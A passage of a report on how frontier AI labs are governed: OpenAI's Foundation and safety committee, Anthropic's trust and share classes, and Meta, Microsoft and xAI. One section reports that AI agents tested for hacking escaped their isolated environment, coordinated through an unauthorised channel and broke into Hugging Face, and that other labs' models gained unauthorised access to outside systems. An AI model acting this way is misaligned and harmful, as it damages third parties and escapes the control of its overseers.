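David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run companies that OpenAI features as customers on its website. Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs Sierra, a business partner of OpenAI. The *Report Card* adds that Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo held shares in the chip company Cerebras when OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with it, about two months after the agreement with California. It puts Altman's personal stakes in companies that do business with OpenAI at more than $2 billion. These ties make OpenAI's own judgement of who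 is independent less reassuring, though they don't prove that any director made a bad decision.

### Is the safety committee doing anything?

The best evidence that the committee has some influence is Kolter's testimony at the Musk trial. He said the committee had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay a model, and had caused other delays by requesting more information before its final review. He said nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026), which reviewed roughly the first ten months of the agreements, called this encouraging but noted that the public didn't know when or why the committee had acted.

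Taylor's testimony suggested the opposite. Asked whether the nonprofit had its own AI safety researchers, he described it as a "grantmaking organization" and said the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". This was accurate as an answer about research staff, but it was an odd description of a nonprofit whose main job, under the agreements, is to make sure the company puts safety first.

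The review found no public sign that the Foundation had staff dedicated to overseeing the company. The committee's members are part-time directors responsible for supervising one of the largest and fastest-moving research programmes in the world. The agreements allow them to get help from the company's employees, and they may be doing so, but those employees would then be helping to check their own managers.

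In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The committee exists to prevent this kind of accident. About 1,200 agents had been exchanging messages through an unauthorised channel, and around 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". They resumed testing on 7 July after the agents had crashed an internal server. About a week after the attack, once Hugging Face had made it public, OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible.

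A veto over releases would not have helped, because OpenAI had not released the models. The committee's broader authority over how OpenAI develops models might have helped, but only if somebody had told its members about the earlier warnings. It is not publicly known whether anyone did. OpenAI later said the committee would oversee its investigation.

Not For Private Gain checked OpenAI against each point in the agreements and found it compliant, or presumably compliant, with most. It marked three commitments as potentially breached: putting the mission first on safety, giving the Foundation enough resources, and having a majority of independent directors. These three matter most and are also the hardest to judge from outside. The group had campaigned against the restructuring and was unlikely to be generous, which makes its many findings of compliance more believable.

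OpenAI argues that the new structure aligns the mission with commercial success. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025) called it the strongest mission-focused governance in the industry and argued that the Foundation would have more to spend as the company grew. Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company. The dismissal of Altman was arguably an attempt to do so, and the delays Kolter described look like small successes, but neither shows that the board could prevail in a serious dispute with the company's managers.

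### The country's richest charity

The Foundation began 2025 with about $14 million on hand and ended it with about $167 billion in assets, more than Harvard University or the Gates Foundation. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), quoting a New York Times report on the Foundation's tax filing, breaks the total down into $140.2 billion of equity in the company and $26.8 billion in rights to further shares.

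The Foundation gave away about $41 million in 2025, or 25 cents for every $1,000 of its year-end assets. Nearly all of it went out in December, in grants totalling $40.5 million to 208 community organisations, according to the OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund*. The comparison is a little unfair, because the Foundation had held its new stake for only two months and can't easily sell shares in a private company.

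The Foundation's giving sped up in 2026. In March it said it expected to spend at least $1 billion over the next year on life sciences, jobs, community programmes and making society more resilient to AI. By early December it had approved $1 billion in grants in eight months and paid out several hundred million, according to IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026).

That is a lot for a new organisation to spend well. It is also about 0.6% of the Foundation's assets at the end of 2025. American law requires private foundations to pay out roughly 5% of their assets a year, which would be more than $8 billion, but the OpenAI Foundation is not legally a private foundation. It has promised $25 billion for curing diseases and AI resilience, which would take 25 years at $1 billion a year. Altman has said he expects OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of 2026. If he is even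 roughly right, money for dealing with the consequences would be most useful soon.

Not For Private Gain also raises the concern that the Foundation will pay for things that benefit the company. In June 2026 the Foundation became a founding partner of RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps workers adapt to AI. Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic appeared to be contributing to it using company resources.

### California goes to court

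On 16 November 2026 Bonta sued both OpenAI and its Foundation over the Hugging Face attack. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew to be dangerous, and misled the public about its precautions. OpenAI had admitted to investigators that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

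The state wants court orders that would force OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged violations, plus penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. Unless the court counts an enormous number of violations, the orders would matter far more to OpenAI than the penalties.

In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit appeared to single the company out over a problem every major lab had identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and to its stronger safeguards. His objection is partly supported by the fact that models from Anthropic and Meta had also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, although Not For Private Gain considered OpenAI's case arguably the most serious.

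Bonta sued under California's laws on unfair business practices and public nuisance, which he could also have used against a company with no nonprofit attached. But the complaint raises doubts about how well the 2025 agreement was working. OpenAI had promised regular meetings and timely information about its operations. A year later, the state complained that it had needed subpoenas and had received little beyond public material and redacted messages.

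### Plans to list

OpenAI is reportedly planning to sell shares to the public in 2027 or sooner, and the end of Musk's trial removed one obstacle. Republican politicians have raised another obstacle. Ten state attorneys general have asked the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets, to examine Altman's outside business interests before a listing, and a House of Representatives committee has opened an investigation.

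The Foundation could keep control of OpenAI after a stock market listing. OpenAI could sell ordinary shares that carry no vote on directors, and the agreements require the Foundation's approval for almost any other kind of share. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Class N powers and the safety committee's contract will remain unchanged after a listing.

The Foundation would gain from a listing because it could sell some of its ordinary shares to pay for grants without losing its right to appoint directors. But a listing would also make it harder for the board to act against the company's managers. In 2023 the directors faced several hundred employees with shares to sell. After a listing, any OpenAI shareholder, including the Foundation, could lose money within minutes of a decision to dismiss the chief executive or hold back a model.

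## Anthropic: a public benefit corporation with a trust that elects directors

Anthropic's seven founders left OpenAI around the end of 2020, less than two years after OpenAI moved most of its staff into the capped-profit company. In January 2021 they started a lab to pursue their own approach to AI safety. They made it a public benefit corporation (PBC), which could sell ordinary shares from the start. They later gave a group of outsiders who held no shares the power to elect most of its directors.

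### Why not a charity

Anthropic calls the PBC "a structure consistent with our commitment to" AI safety and responsibility in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it had to file before selling shares to the public. That is a reason to prefer a PBC to an ordinary company, but it doesn't explain why the founders didn't set up a charity instead.

The likely reason is money. OpenAI had already attached a company to its charity because donations would not cover the cost of AGI. A new PBC could offer investors uncapped returns and give its staff shares that might become very valuable. The PBC also had no charitable assets, so nobody could later accuse it of taking them. The $141 billion that Anthropic raised before it went public is roughly a thousand times the donations OpenAI's nonprofit received.

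A charity's directors usually choose their own successors, an advantage the founders gave up by forming a PBC. A PBC's shareholders elect its directors. PBC law allows those directors to put the mission first, but it gives shareholders no reason to elect people who will.

Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust to fill this gap. Its trustees choose most of the company's directors, much as a charity's board would, while investors keep their claim on the profits.

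### Who the trustees are

The trust has five seats, which Anthropic says are for "financially disinterested" people with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, according to the LessWrong post *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026).

The founders helped to choose the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, the legal scholar who favours a federal charter for frontier labs, told Stokel-Walker (*As Anthropic Goes Public*, 2026) that their involvement might help preserve the mission or might raise doubts about the trustees' independence. He called relying on five people "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

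Four people held seats in late October 2026:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative
- Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security, a national security think tank
- Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, who joined in the summer
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist, who joined in October

The fifth seat had been empty since August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, left it to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*).

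There is no sign that the prospect of a job affected anything Cuéllar did as a trustee. But his move shows a weakness in the idea of disinterested trustees. A trustee who owns no shares may still hope to work for the company one day, and so have a reason to stay on good terms with its managers while choosing the directors who oversee them.

### The trust's directors

The trust's right to elect directors grew in stages. Under an earlier version of the company's charter, the last stage took effect in November 2024 (Longterm Wiki, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*). The trust did not fill a majority of the board seats until 2026. Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors, joined the board that February (Bloomberg, *Anthropic Names Former Microsoft, GM Executive Liddell to Board*, 2026). On 14 April the trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis.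 This gave the trust four of the seven directors, including Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, and Jay Kreps, a software executive.

The majority lasted only a few weeks, because Kreps resigned in May. loops presumed that he had a conflict of interest. By 7 October the trust had still not replaced him, which left six directors:

| Chosen by | Directors in early October 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| The trust | Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell, Vas Narasimhan |
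| Holders of common shares | Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei |
| Investors holding preferred shares | Yasmin Razavi |

The chief executive, Dario Amodei, could normally break a tied board vote. He would therefore have decided the matter if the trust's three directors had voted one way and the other three the opposite way.

No such split is publicly known, and the trustees may have been looking carefully for the right person. Still, they went more than four months without the majority that the trust exists to provide. During that time Anthropic sent regulators a draft of its listing documents, amended its charter and planned a new share that would give the founders control of most shareholder votes. A fourth trust director would have mattered more then than at almost any earlier point.

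### Changing or overriding the trust

Anthropic's charter originally let shareholders change the trust's powers, and the required majority rose as the trust gained seats. Until November 2025, a change needed 75% of most of the voting power, or majorities of the founders' and investors' shares. After that, it needed 85% of the voting power, or a route that included 75% of the founders' voting common stock, according to Longterm Wiki. Either rule let a broad alliance of founders and investors, but not a narrow majority of shareholders, change the trust's powers.

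The charter in force in October 2026 contained no such override. Converting the trust's special stock into ordinary shares required the consent of both the trust and large majorities of several share classes. loops therefore reasoned that any way to dissolve the trust over its trustees' objections must be in the trust agreement, a separate document that Anthropic had not published. A private "Voting Agreement" might also have bound the trust to appoint directors in particular ways.

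The secrecy made the trust hard to judge as Anthropic's stock market listing approached. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, reported on 22 October that the trust could block important company decisions under rules that Anthropic had not disclosed. The report could mean that the trust has a direct veto, or only that its four directors can outvote the other three. A direct veto would protect the mission better, because the trustees could use it without first persuading directors.

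### The five classes of shares

The listing documents divide Anthropic's stock into five classes. Three have no economic rights and exist to allocate votes.

| Class | Holders | Votes | Economic rights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | The public, founders and other shareholders | One per share, up to 49.9% of the general vote in total | Full |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | None |
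| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of the general vote | None |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, unless the law requires one | Full |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | None |

**Class A** is the only class the public can buy. It has no end date and does not convert into anything else. The founders also own about 240 million Class A shares each, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Together they hold about 1.7 billion shares, or roughly 10% of the company.

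Class E gives employees a say in a few decisions. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that their votes would break ties on some corporate issues. Those votes may matter most against the trust, since Mowshowitz concluded from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule it.

**Class F** consists of a single share, which belongs to the Founder LLC. The LLC's members are the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, who are Anthropic's chief executive and president, and five colleagues: Jack Clark, Tom Brown, Christopher Olah, Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish. Dina (2026) reported in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* that Mann, whom Anthropic has often called a co-founder, is not a member and has no say in the share's vote. Each of the seven members has pledged to give away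 80% of their Anthropic shares, and can give away up to 98% without losing their say in the Class F vote.

**Class N** shares belong mainly to Anthropic's business partners, including Amazon and Google. Amazon's agreement caps its stake at 12% (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). A Class N share generally becomes a Class A share when its holder sells it to an unaffiliated buyer. The buyer then gains a vote, which dilutes the votes of other Class A holders but not the founders' 50.1%.

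Anthropic has also set up a Public Benefit Fund, which holds 846.8 million Class N shares, roughly 5% of the company. The shares were worth about $70 billion at the price in the November listing. The fund will give to charities and may help people whom AI has harmed, such as workers who lose their jobs to automation.

Class T is also a single share, and it has no expiry date. Anthropic has planned for the possibility of someone outside the trust holding it. According to a Reuters report in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, directors would still have to follow the charter's provisions on public benefit. This safeguard is weak by itself because PBC law gives directors broad discretion to decide what the public benefit requires.

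### Two shareholder votes

Suppose a shareholder proposes an annual report on how much revenue Anthropic's safety policies cost it. If at least four of the seven founders oppose the proposal and every Class A share votes for it, it gets 49.9% of the vote and fails.

Selling more shares would not change this result. If 10 billion Class A shares vote, the Class F share counts for about 10.04 billion votes. If Anthropic then sells another 2 billion Class A shares, the Class F share counts for about 12.05 billion. The margin would usually be wider than 50.1 to 49.9, because founders who oppose a proposal can also vote their own Class A shares against it.

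If three founders vote in favour, three vote against and one abstains, there is no majority to direct the Class F share, so its votes generally divide in the same proportion as the Class A votes. If the Class A votes are 60 to 40 in favour, the proposal passes by the same margin.

| | First vote: for | First vote: against | Second vote: for | Second vote: against |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
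| Class A shares | 49.9% | 0% | 29.9% | 20.0% |
| Class F share | 0% | 50.1% | 30.1% | 20.0% |
| Total | 49.9% | 50.1% | 60.0% | 40.0% |

The deadlock rule gives the founders a strong reason to settle their differences in private, because outside investors decide if they can't. It also means no single founder controls the company. Dario Amodei needs three of the other six to agree with him. By contrast, Musk would have appointed four of the seven directors in the company he proposed for OpenAI in 2017.

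### Who decides what

The trust elects four directors. Through the Class F share, the founders choose the other three and decide most other shareholder votes. Dario and Daniela Amodei hold two of those three seats. Before the listing, investors with preferred shares chose the third director, but the founders now make that choice. Anthropic had asked its shareholders to approve the new structure, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*.

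Neither the trust nor the Founder LLC runs Anthropic day to day. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that Anthropic, in its S-1, explicitly denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. Trustees advise the company's leaders and choose the directors who supervise those leaders. They also receive advance notice of certain major steps, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model to another party.

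If the trustees thought Anthropic was about to release a dangerous model, they could advise against it, but they couldn't order the company to stop unless they have the kind of veto that the Wall Street Journal article hinted at. They would have to persuade their four directors, who could outvote the other three and tell the managers to wait. If the managers refused, the board could dismiss Dario Amodei as chief executive. If the four directors sided with the managers, the trustees could replace them, though they might struggle to find willing and qualified successors before the release.

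The founders could resist by keeping Amodei on the board even after he lost his job as chief executive. With the employees' support, they might also be able to overrule the trust.

OpenAI's arrangement is more direct, at least on paper, because the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board has explicit authority to halt a release. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement for Anthropic's managers to refer such decisions to the board.

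### When the founders leave

A founder leaves the Founder LLC by quitting, dying, selling too many shares or being removed for "cause". The Class F share disappears once the LLC has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Class A holders would then decide general shareholder votes and elect the three directors whom the trust doesn't choose. The trust would still elect the majority, and the founders could no longer block it.

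The board would also divide into three groups of similar size, with each director serving a three-year term. Only about a third of the seats would come up for election in any year, which would slow anyone trying to take over the company by winning board elections. The trust's four seats already prevent anyone else from winning a majority, so the staggered terms would matter most if the Class T share lost its power.

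All of this could be a long way off, because each founder can name a confidential, ranked list of successors. According to a Reuters report on a draft of the filing, in Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), successors count towards the minimum of three. The Class F share could therefore outlast all seven founders and pass to people the public has never heard of. Anthropic justifies the founders' control by calling them "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", but that may not be true of their successors.

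### Protection from the market, or from everyone

The main argument for the structure is that developing AI carefully will sometimes cost money, and shareholders focused on the short term will object. The founders own only about a tenth of the company. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* observes that without the Class F share, they would have a limited voice once the public could buy shares. Public investors could then elect three directors and put constant pressure on the other four.

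Anthropic has already passed up revenue. It restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, and has not built image or video generators, to save computing power for research and safety. It also refused terms that the Pentagon wanted for the use of its models. But it made these choices before it had public shareholders. They are evidence about the founders' priorities, but they don't show whether the new share classes will change any decisions.

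Founder control is also fairly common. About half of the American technology companies that went public in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that technology companies with several classes have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with one class trailed by 2.4 points. This doesn't prove that founder control improves performance, since founders can more easily demand extra votes when investors already expect the company to do well.

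Unlike investors who want a vote, critics who care mainly about safety worry that the structure protects the founders' judgement whether or not it is sound. If competition pushed the founders into taking more risk, the Class F share would protect that decision from shareholders just as it would protect a cautious one. The trust is supposed to check the founders, so it matters a great deal whether they can overrule it.

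The need for employees' support offers some protection. Anthropic's staff might side with the trust against a reckless decision, and the founders could not easily ignore them. But staff may side against their overseers, as OpenAI's did in November 2023. A fight between the trust and the founders would also probably reduce the value of Anthropic employees' shares. The founders could reasonably expect to win the employees' votes in such a crisis.

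Mowshowitz adds that the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The current trustees' backgrounds support this view. They have run a health charity, a think tank, a central bank and large scientific projects, and none is best known for work on AI safety, the first kind of expertise on Anthropic's list. The trust once had more safety expertise, as its first five trustees included Paul Christiano, the safety researcher who joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026.

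Trustees who choose directors may not need to evaluate models themselves. Bernanke has made major decisions under pressure, and Stubbs has spent decades weighing scientific evidence. But trustees must be able to tell when directors are failing. In late October the board's safety and risk committee consisted of Narasimhan and Liddell. Narasimhan's experience with drugs that could harm patients seems relevant, but like Bernanke and Stubbs, neither committee member has a background in AI research. They will depend heavily on what the company's own experts tell them.

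Because the trust controls most board seats, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from some of the usual rules on board independence. KSL reports that Anthropic is using the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, one of its founders, on the board committee that handles nominations and corporate governance. Listed companies normally leave this work to independent directors, though the role doesn't give her a say over which directors the trust chooses.

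Anthropic needs computing power however its founders and trustees vote. Mowshowitz puts its commitments to buy compute at roughly $800 billion. Rijo reports that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets. Google's Class N shares carry no vote, but such a target could still influence a safety decision. If holding back a model meant missing the target, directors would have to consider the lost funding as well as the lost sales. Weiss warned about this informal control, which none of the five share classes removes.

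### What Anthropic told investors

In the filing, Anthropic warned buyers of Class A shares that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a shareholder vote. It also warned that its structure could lead to decisions that conflict with "short-, medium-, or long-term financial interests" and reduce the value of the shares.

Anthropic has told its shareholders that some decisions might not serve their interests even in the long term, whereas most companies that spend money on a good cause say that it will pay off eventually. The warning protects the company, because investors who lose money will find it harder to argue that Anthropic misled them about its priorities.

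Mowshowitz thought that Anthropic had nevertheless played down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, to sound as much like a normal company as possible. For example, it would not slow down its development of AI unless the rest of the industry did too. The warning and this criticism are compatible, because Anthropic has kept the right to give up profit but has not promised to do so.

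In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might pay less for the stock because the company has a legal duty to balance profit with its mission. Any such discount was hard to see when Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. It sold 980 million shares at $83 each in a base offering of about $81 billion. The Associated Press' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) reported that the shares rose 17% on the first day, valuing the company at about $1.75 trillion. They fell below $83 within a week, but by 4 December they were about 45% above that price, according to Fortune.

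Even if Anthropic had received all $81 billion, that and the $131 billion it already had would cover only about a quarter of its compute commitments. It will have to earn or raise the rest, so it still has to please investors who can't outvote it.

The listing made it easier for shareholders to sue over how the directors balance profit and mission. While a PBC is private, Delaware requires shareholders to hold a 2% stake to bring such a suit, which would have been worth $35 billion at the first-day valuation. Now that the company is listed, $2 million worth of shares is enough.

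## Meta, Microsoft and xAI: frontier labs tied to larger businesses

Meta and Microsoft already had large businesses that could pay for AI research, much as Google pays for DeepMind, whereas Anthropic's founders designed new classes of shares to raise money from the public without losing control. Elon Musk founded xAI as a separate company in 2023 and merged it into SpaceX, his rocket company, in 2026.

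### Meta's open lab

In December 2013, a month before Google bought DeepMind, Mark Zuckerberg hired Yann LeCun to start a research lab at Facebook (now Meta), which became known as FAIR. LeCun was a professor at New York University and a pioneer of neural networks that recognise images. He took the job on condition that he could stay in New York, keep his university post and let the lab publish its work.

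Freedom to publish attracted academics who wanted to stay visible in their field. It posed little risk to Facebook because the company sold advertising, and rivals who read its papers were unlikely to take its customers. FAIR also gave away PyTorch, a software toolkit for building neural networks. Much of the industry adopted it, and outsiders improved it for free.

Zuckerberg applied the same reasoning to Llama, a family of language models that Meta began releasing in 2023. In July 2024 he argued that giving Llama away did not undercut Meta's revenue, because Meta did not make its money by selling access to models. The business case was sound, but no charter or trust protected the lab's openness, so it would last only while it suited the business. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI labs on safety, lists Meta's legal structure as "for-profit company".

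By then FAIR was losing influence. In early 2023 Meta had set up a separate product group for generative AI, which took over developing Llama. LeCun was still chief AI scientist, but he doubted that language models could ever reach human-level intelligence, and he did not run the group that built them.

### Meta Superintelligence Labs

Llama 4, released in April 2025, was a disappointment. Meta made its poor reception worse by submitting one version of the model to a popular chatbot ranking and releasing another.

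Zuckerberg responded by replacing the leadership. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares data for training models. The shares carried no votes, but Meta mainly wanted to hire Scale's 28-year-old chief executive, Alexandr Wang. He became Meta's chief AI officer and took charge of all its AI teams, including FAIR, which were grouped as Meta Superintelligence Labs. Zuckerberg also recruited researchers from rival labs with unusually large pay offers.

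Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’*, describe the new name as a rebranding, but the reporting lines also changed. LeCun, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, now reported to someone who had built a data business but never run a research lab. In October Meta cut about 600 jobs from the new organisation, including some at FAIR, but spared the group building its next frontier model. The same month, The Information reported that Meta had added a further review before FAIR could publish papers and that LeCun had considered stepping down.

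LeCun announced his departure in November 2025. He said he wanted to build systems that learn how the physical world works, remember what happens and plan ahead, and he thought many of their uses would lie outside Meta's business. In a January 2026 interview with the Financial Times he was blunter, saying that Zuckerberg had lost confidence in the people behind Llama 4, that Wang lacked research experience, and that the new hires were committed to language models, which he considered a dead end for superintelligence.

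LeCun had lost an internal argument, so his account is one-sided. Zuckerberg's choice was also defensible, because Meta was behind in language models and LeCun, its most senior scientist, didn't believe in them. But LeCun's conditions had held for nearly 12 years only because Zuckerberg was content with them, and LeCun had no way to enforce them when that changed.

The new organisation has produced better models. In August 2026 Meta's best model ranked ahead of any model Google was selling. Meta then launched Muse, which *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (Albergotti, 2026) describes as a family of open source models and an AI assistant. Zuckerberg had written in July 2025 that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced, but Muse suggests that the company has kept some of its openness. It now decides model by model what to open-source, whereas LeCun had secured a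 general freedom for his researchers.

Meta has found it harder to keep people. Tulloch, a prominent researcher, had put off leaving only until Muse was released. Two weeks earlier Meta had hired Luke Metz, who had left OpenAI for the startup Thinking Machines and returned to OpenAI earlier in the year (Fried, 2026, *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz*). *Mark Zuckerberg's Meta bet that AI would shrink its management ranks* (Tronco, 2026) reports that Meta spent a year telling managers to write code, then asked some engineers in an important AI division whether they would like to lead teams again.

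Meta funds its AI work from advertising, which supplies nearly all of its revenue, and from borrowing. MediaPost's *Meta Hires Thinking Machines Lab Co-Founder For 'Superintelligence' Efforts* (2026) reports that the company plans to spend more than $600 billion in the United States over three years. Zuckerberg wants to give everyone a "personal superintelligence", which fits Meta's existing business because the assistant could run inside its apps and on its smart glasses.

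Meta also wants to use AI to cut its own costs, but in August 2026 AI was not yet good enough for that. The company reportedly dropped an AI-focused restructuring in which it would have laid off thousands of people (Shanklin, 2026, *Meta reportedly abandoned an AI-focused restructuring plan*).

### Microsoft's contract not to compete

Microsoft had invested in OpenAI since 2019. Goldman and Kahn report that its deal with OpenAI barred it from pursuing AGI itself and capped the computing power it could use to train any model. The ban on pursuing AGI was due to last until 2030, according to The Decoder.

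Both limits protected OpenAI from Microsoft, its funder, which had a licence to OpenAI's technology and far more computers. Without the limits, Microsoft could have studied OpenAI's methods and used them to train a bigger model. In exchange for accepting them, Microsoft could sell frontier models without paying for a second frontier research programme.

Microsoft's licence also excluded AGI, which made this riskier for the company. It could lose access to new technology just when it became most valuable, without having been free to develop its own. The contract therefore needed a workable definition of AGI. OpenAI's Charter defines it as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, but two companies could argue for years about whether a system meets that definition. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traces how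 the definition changed. An undisclosed agreement in 2023 reportedly defined AGI as systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to OpenAI's earliest investors, about $100 billion. Under that test, a very profitable chatbot might count as AGI, while a system that could do most human jobs might not if it earned too little.

The crisis at OpenAI in November 2023 showed how suddenly Microsoft's supplier could collapse. Four months later, Microsoft hired DeepMind's co-founder Mustafa Suleyman and many of the staff of his startup Inflection. Suleyman had tried and failed to make DeepMind independent of Google, and he now ran a division of another large company. His unit made consumer products such as the Copilot assistant, and Microsoft's contract with OpenAI still restricted what the unit could train. He told Fortune, "For a company of our scale, that's a big limitation."

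In August 2025 the unit released MAI-1-preview, trained on about 15,000 Nvidia H100 chips. xAI had used more than 100,000 for Grok, according to Semafor's *Microsoft unveils powerful new homegrown AI models*. Suleyman presented the smaller number as a sign of efficiency, though the cap may also partly explain it.

### Freed to build

The October 2025 agreement lifted the bar on Microsoft pursuing AGI alone or with other partners, and left it with about 27% of OpenAI. But if Microsoft used OpenAI's intellectual property to develop AGI before anyone had declared AGI, its models still had to stay under a computing threshold, which was "significantly larger" than the systems used to train the leading models of the time (Microsoft, 2025).

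The threshold could still matter within a few years. Suppose it allowed training runs ten times (an invented figure) the size of the largest in 2025. If runs grew by a factor of 2.4 a year, the rate at which Cottier and colleagues found their cost rising, they would reach the threshold in a little over two and a half years. Microsoft can avoid it by not using OpenAI's technology. This may be one reason Microsoft AI's *Building a hill-climbing machine* stresses that the company trains its models from scratch and does not distil them (train them to copy another model's answers) from other labs' models.

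Microsoft and OpenAI loosened their ties again in April 2026. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products still runs until 2032, but it is no longer exclusive. OpenAI will share revenue with Microsoft until 2030, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison took this wording to mean that the AGI clause no longer applied. If so, the companies no longer have to agree on what AGI is to determine what each owes the other.

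Suleyman set up the MAI Superintelligence Team in November 2025, nine days after the October agreement, to pursue "humanist superintelligence", meaning highly capable AI that always works in people's service. He told Fortune that developers should go as fast as possible without causing harm, and that Microsoft would need several years to get fully onto this path. He also wrote, "We reject narratives about a race to AGI", but Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) described the move as an attempt to catch up in that race.

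Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, can overrule Suleyman and has already changed his job. In March 2026 Microsoft split the Copilot work into four parts and put another executive, Jacob Andreou, in charge of the Copilot experience. Herrera (2026), in *The 33-year-old executive Satya Nadella is trusting to save Microsoft’s AI strategy*, describes Andreou as leading the effort to retool Copilot. The reorganisation took Microsoft's best-known AI product away from Suleyman but gave him more time for research. Windows Central's *Microsoft’s latest AI hire frees Mustafa Suleyman to chase superintelligence* presents it as a way to let him concentrate on models.

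Ali Farhadi, who had run the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, joined Microsoft in March and now heads its superintelligence team under Suleyman. In October Microsoft announced MAI-Base-2, a base model, which has finished the first and most expensive stage of training but not the later stages that turn it into a product. Suleyman told staff that it outperformed the base model behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and had needed a quarter of the computing power, according to 凤凰网's *微软AI负责人：自研模型MAI-Base-2性能超OpenAI同类，算力仅其四分之一* (2026), which cites Business Insider. Microsoft could make this comparison because it has confidential information about OpenAI's models.

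Microsoft sells its finished models mainly on price. Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (November 2026) reports that MAI Code 2 achieves 98% of the coding quality of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol for about 40% of the price, and 96% of the performance of Anthropic's Opus 5.5 for 5% of the price. A lab trying to reach AGI first would care more about the remaining gaps of 2% and 4% than about these savings.

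Farhadi told GeekWire (*Microsoft 2.5*, 2026) that future competition in AI would be over cost, reliability, specialisation and deployment at scale. Asked about AGI, he replied, "I don't understand what that means." His team is building a healthcare model with the Mayo Clinic and helping companies adapt models to their own data.

Microsoft is under less pressure to reach AGI first because it owns a large part of OpenAI. If OpenAI gets there first, Microsoft's stake becomes more valuable and its licence lets it sell the models. Microsoft runs its own lab partly to avoid relying on a supplier it doesn't control. It has plenty of money for this. *Microsoft's 11-developer Cowork team is CEO Satya Nadella's template for a company* (Arshad, 2026) reports that the company spent $115.9 billion on equipment in its last fiscal year. But Suleyman's researchers have to compete for that equipment with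 Microsoft's cloud customers, including OpenAI.

### xAI and the benefit it dropped

Musk incorporated xAI in Nevada in March 2023 as an ordinary company. A month later it became a benefit corporation, Nevada's equivalent of a public benefit corporation, according to the Future of Life Institute. Its charter vaguely promised "a material positive impact on society and the environment", which could cover almost anything.

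xAI ended its status as a benefit corporation in May 2024 without telling the public. It still claimed that status as late as May 2025, in the lawsuit that accused OpenAI of abandoning its mission.

xAI gave no public reason for the change. It raised $6 billion from investors in the same month, so they might have asked for it. But Anthropic has raised far more as a public benefit corporation, and the status would have placed few real limits on Musk. He may simply have wanted to avoid the annual reports on public benefit that Nevada requires.

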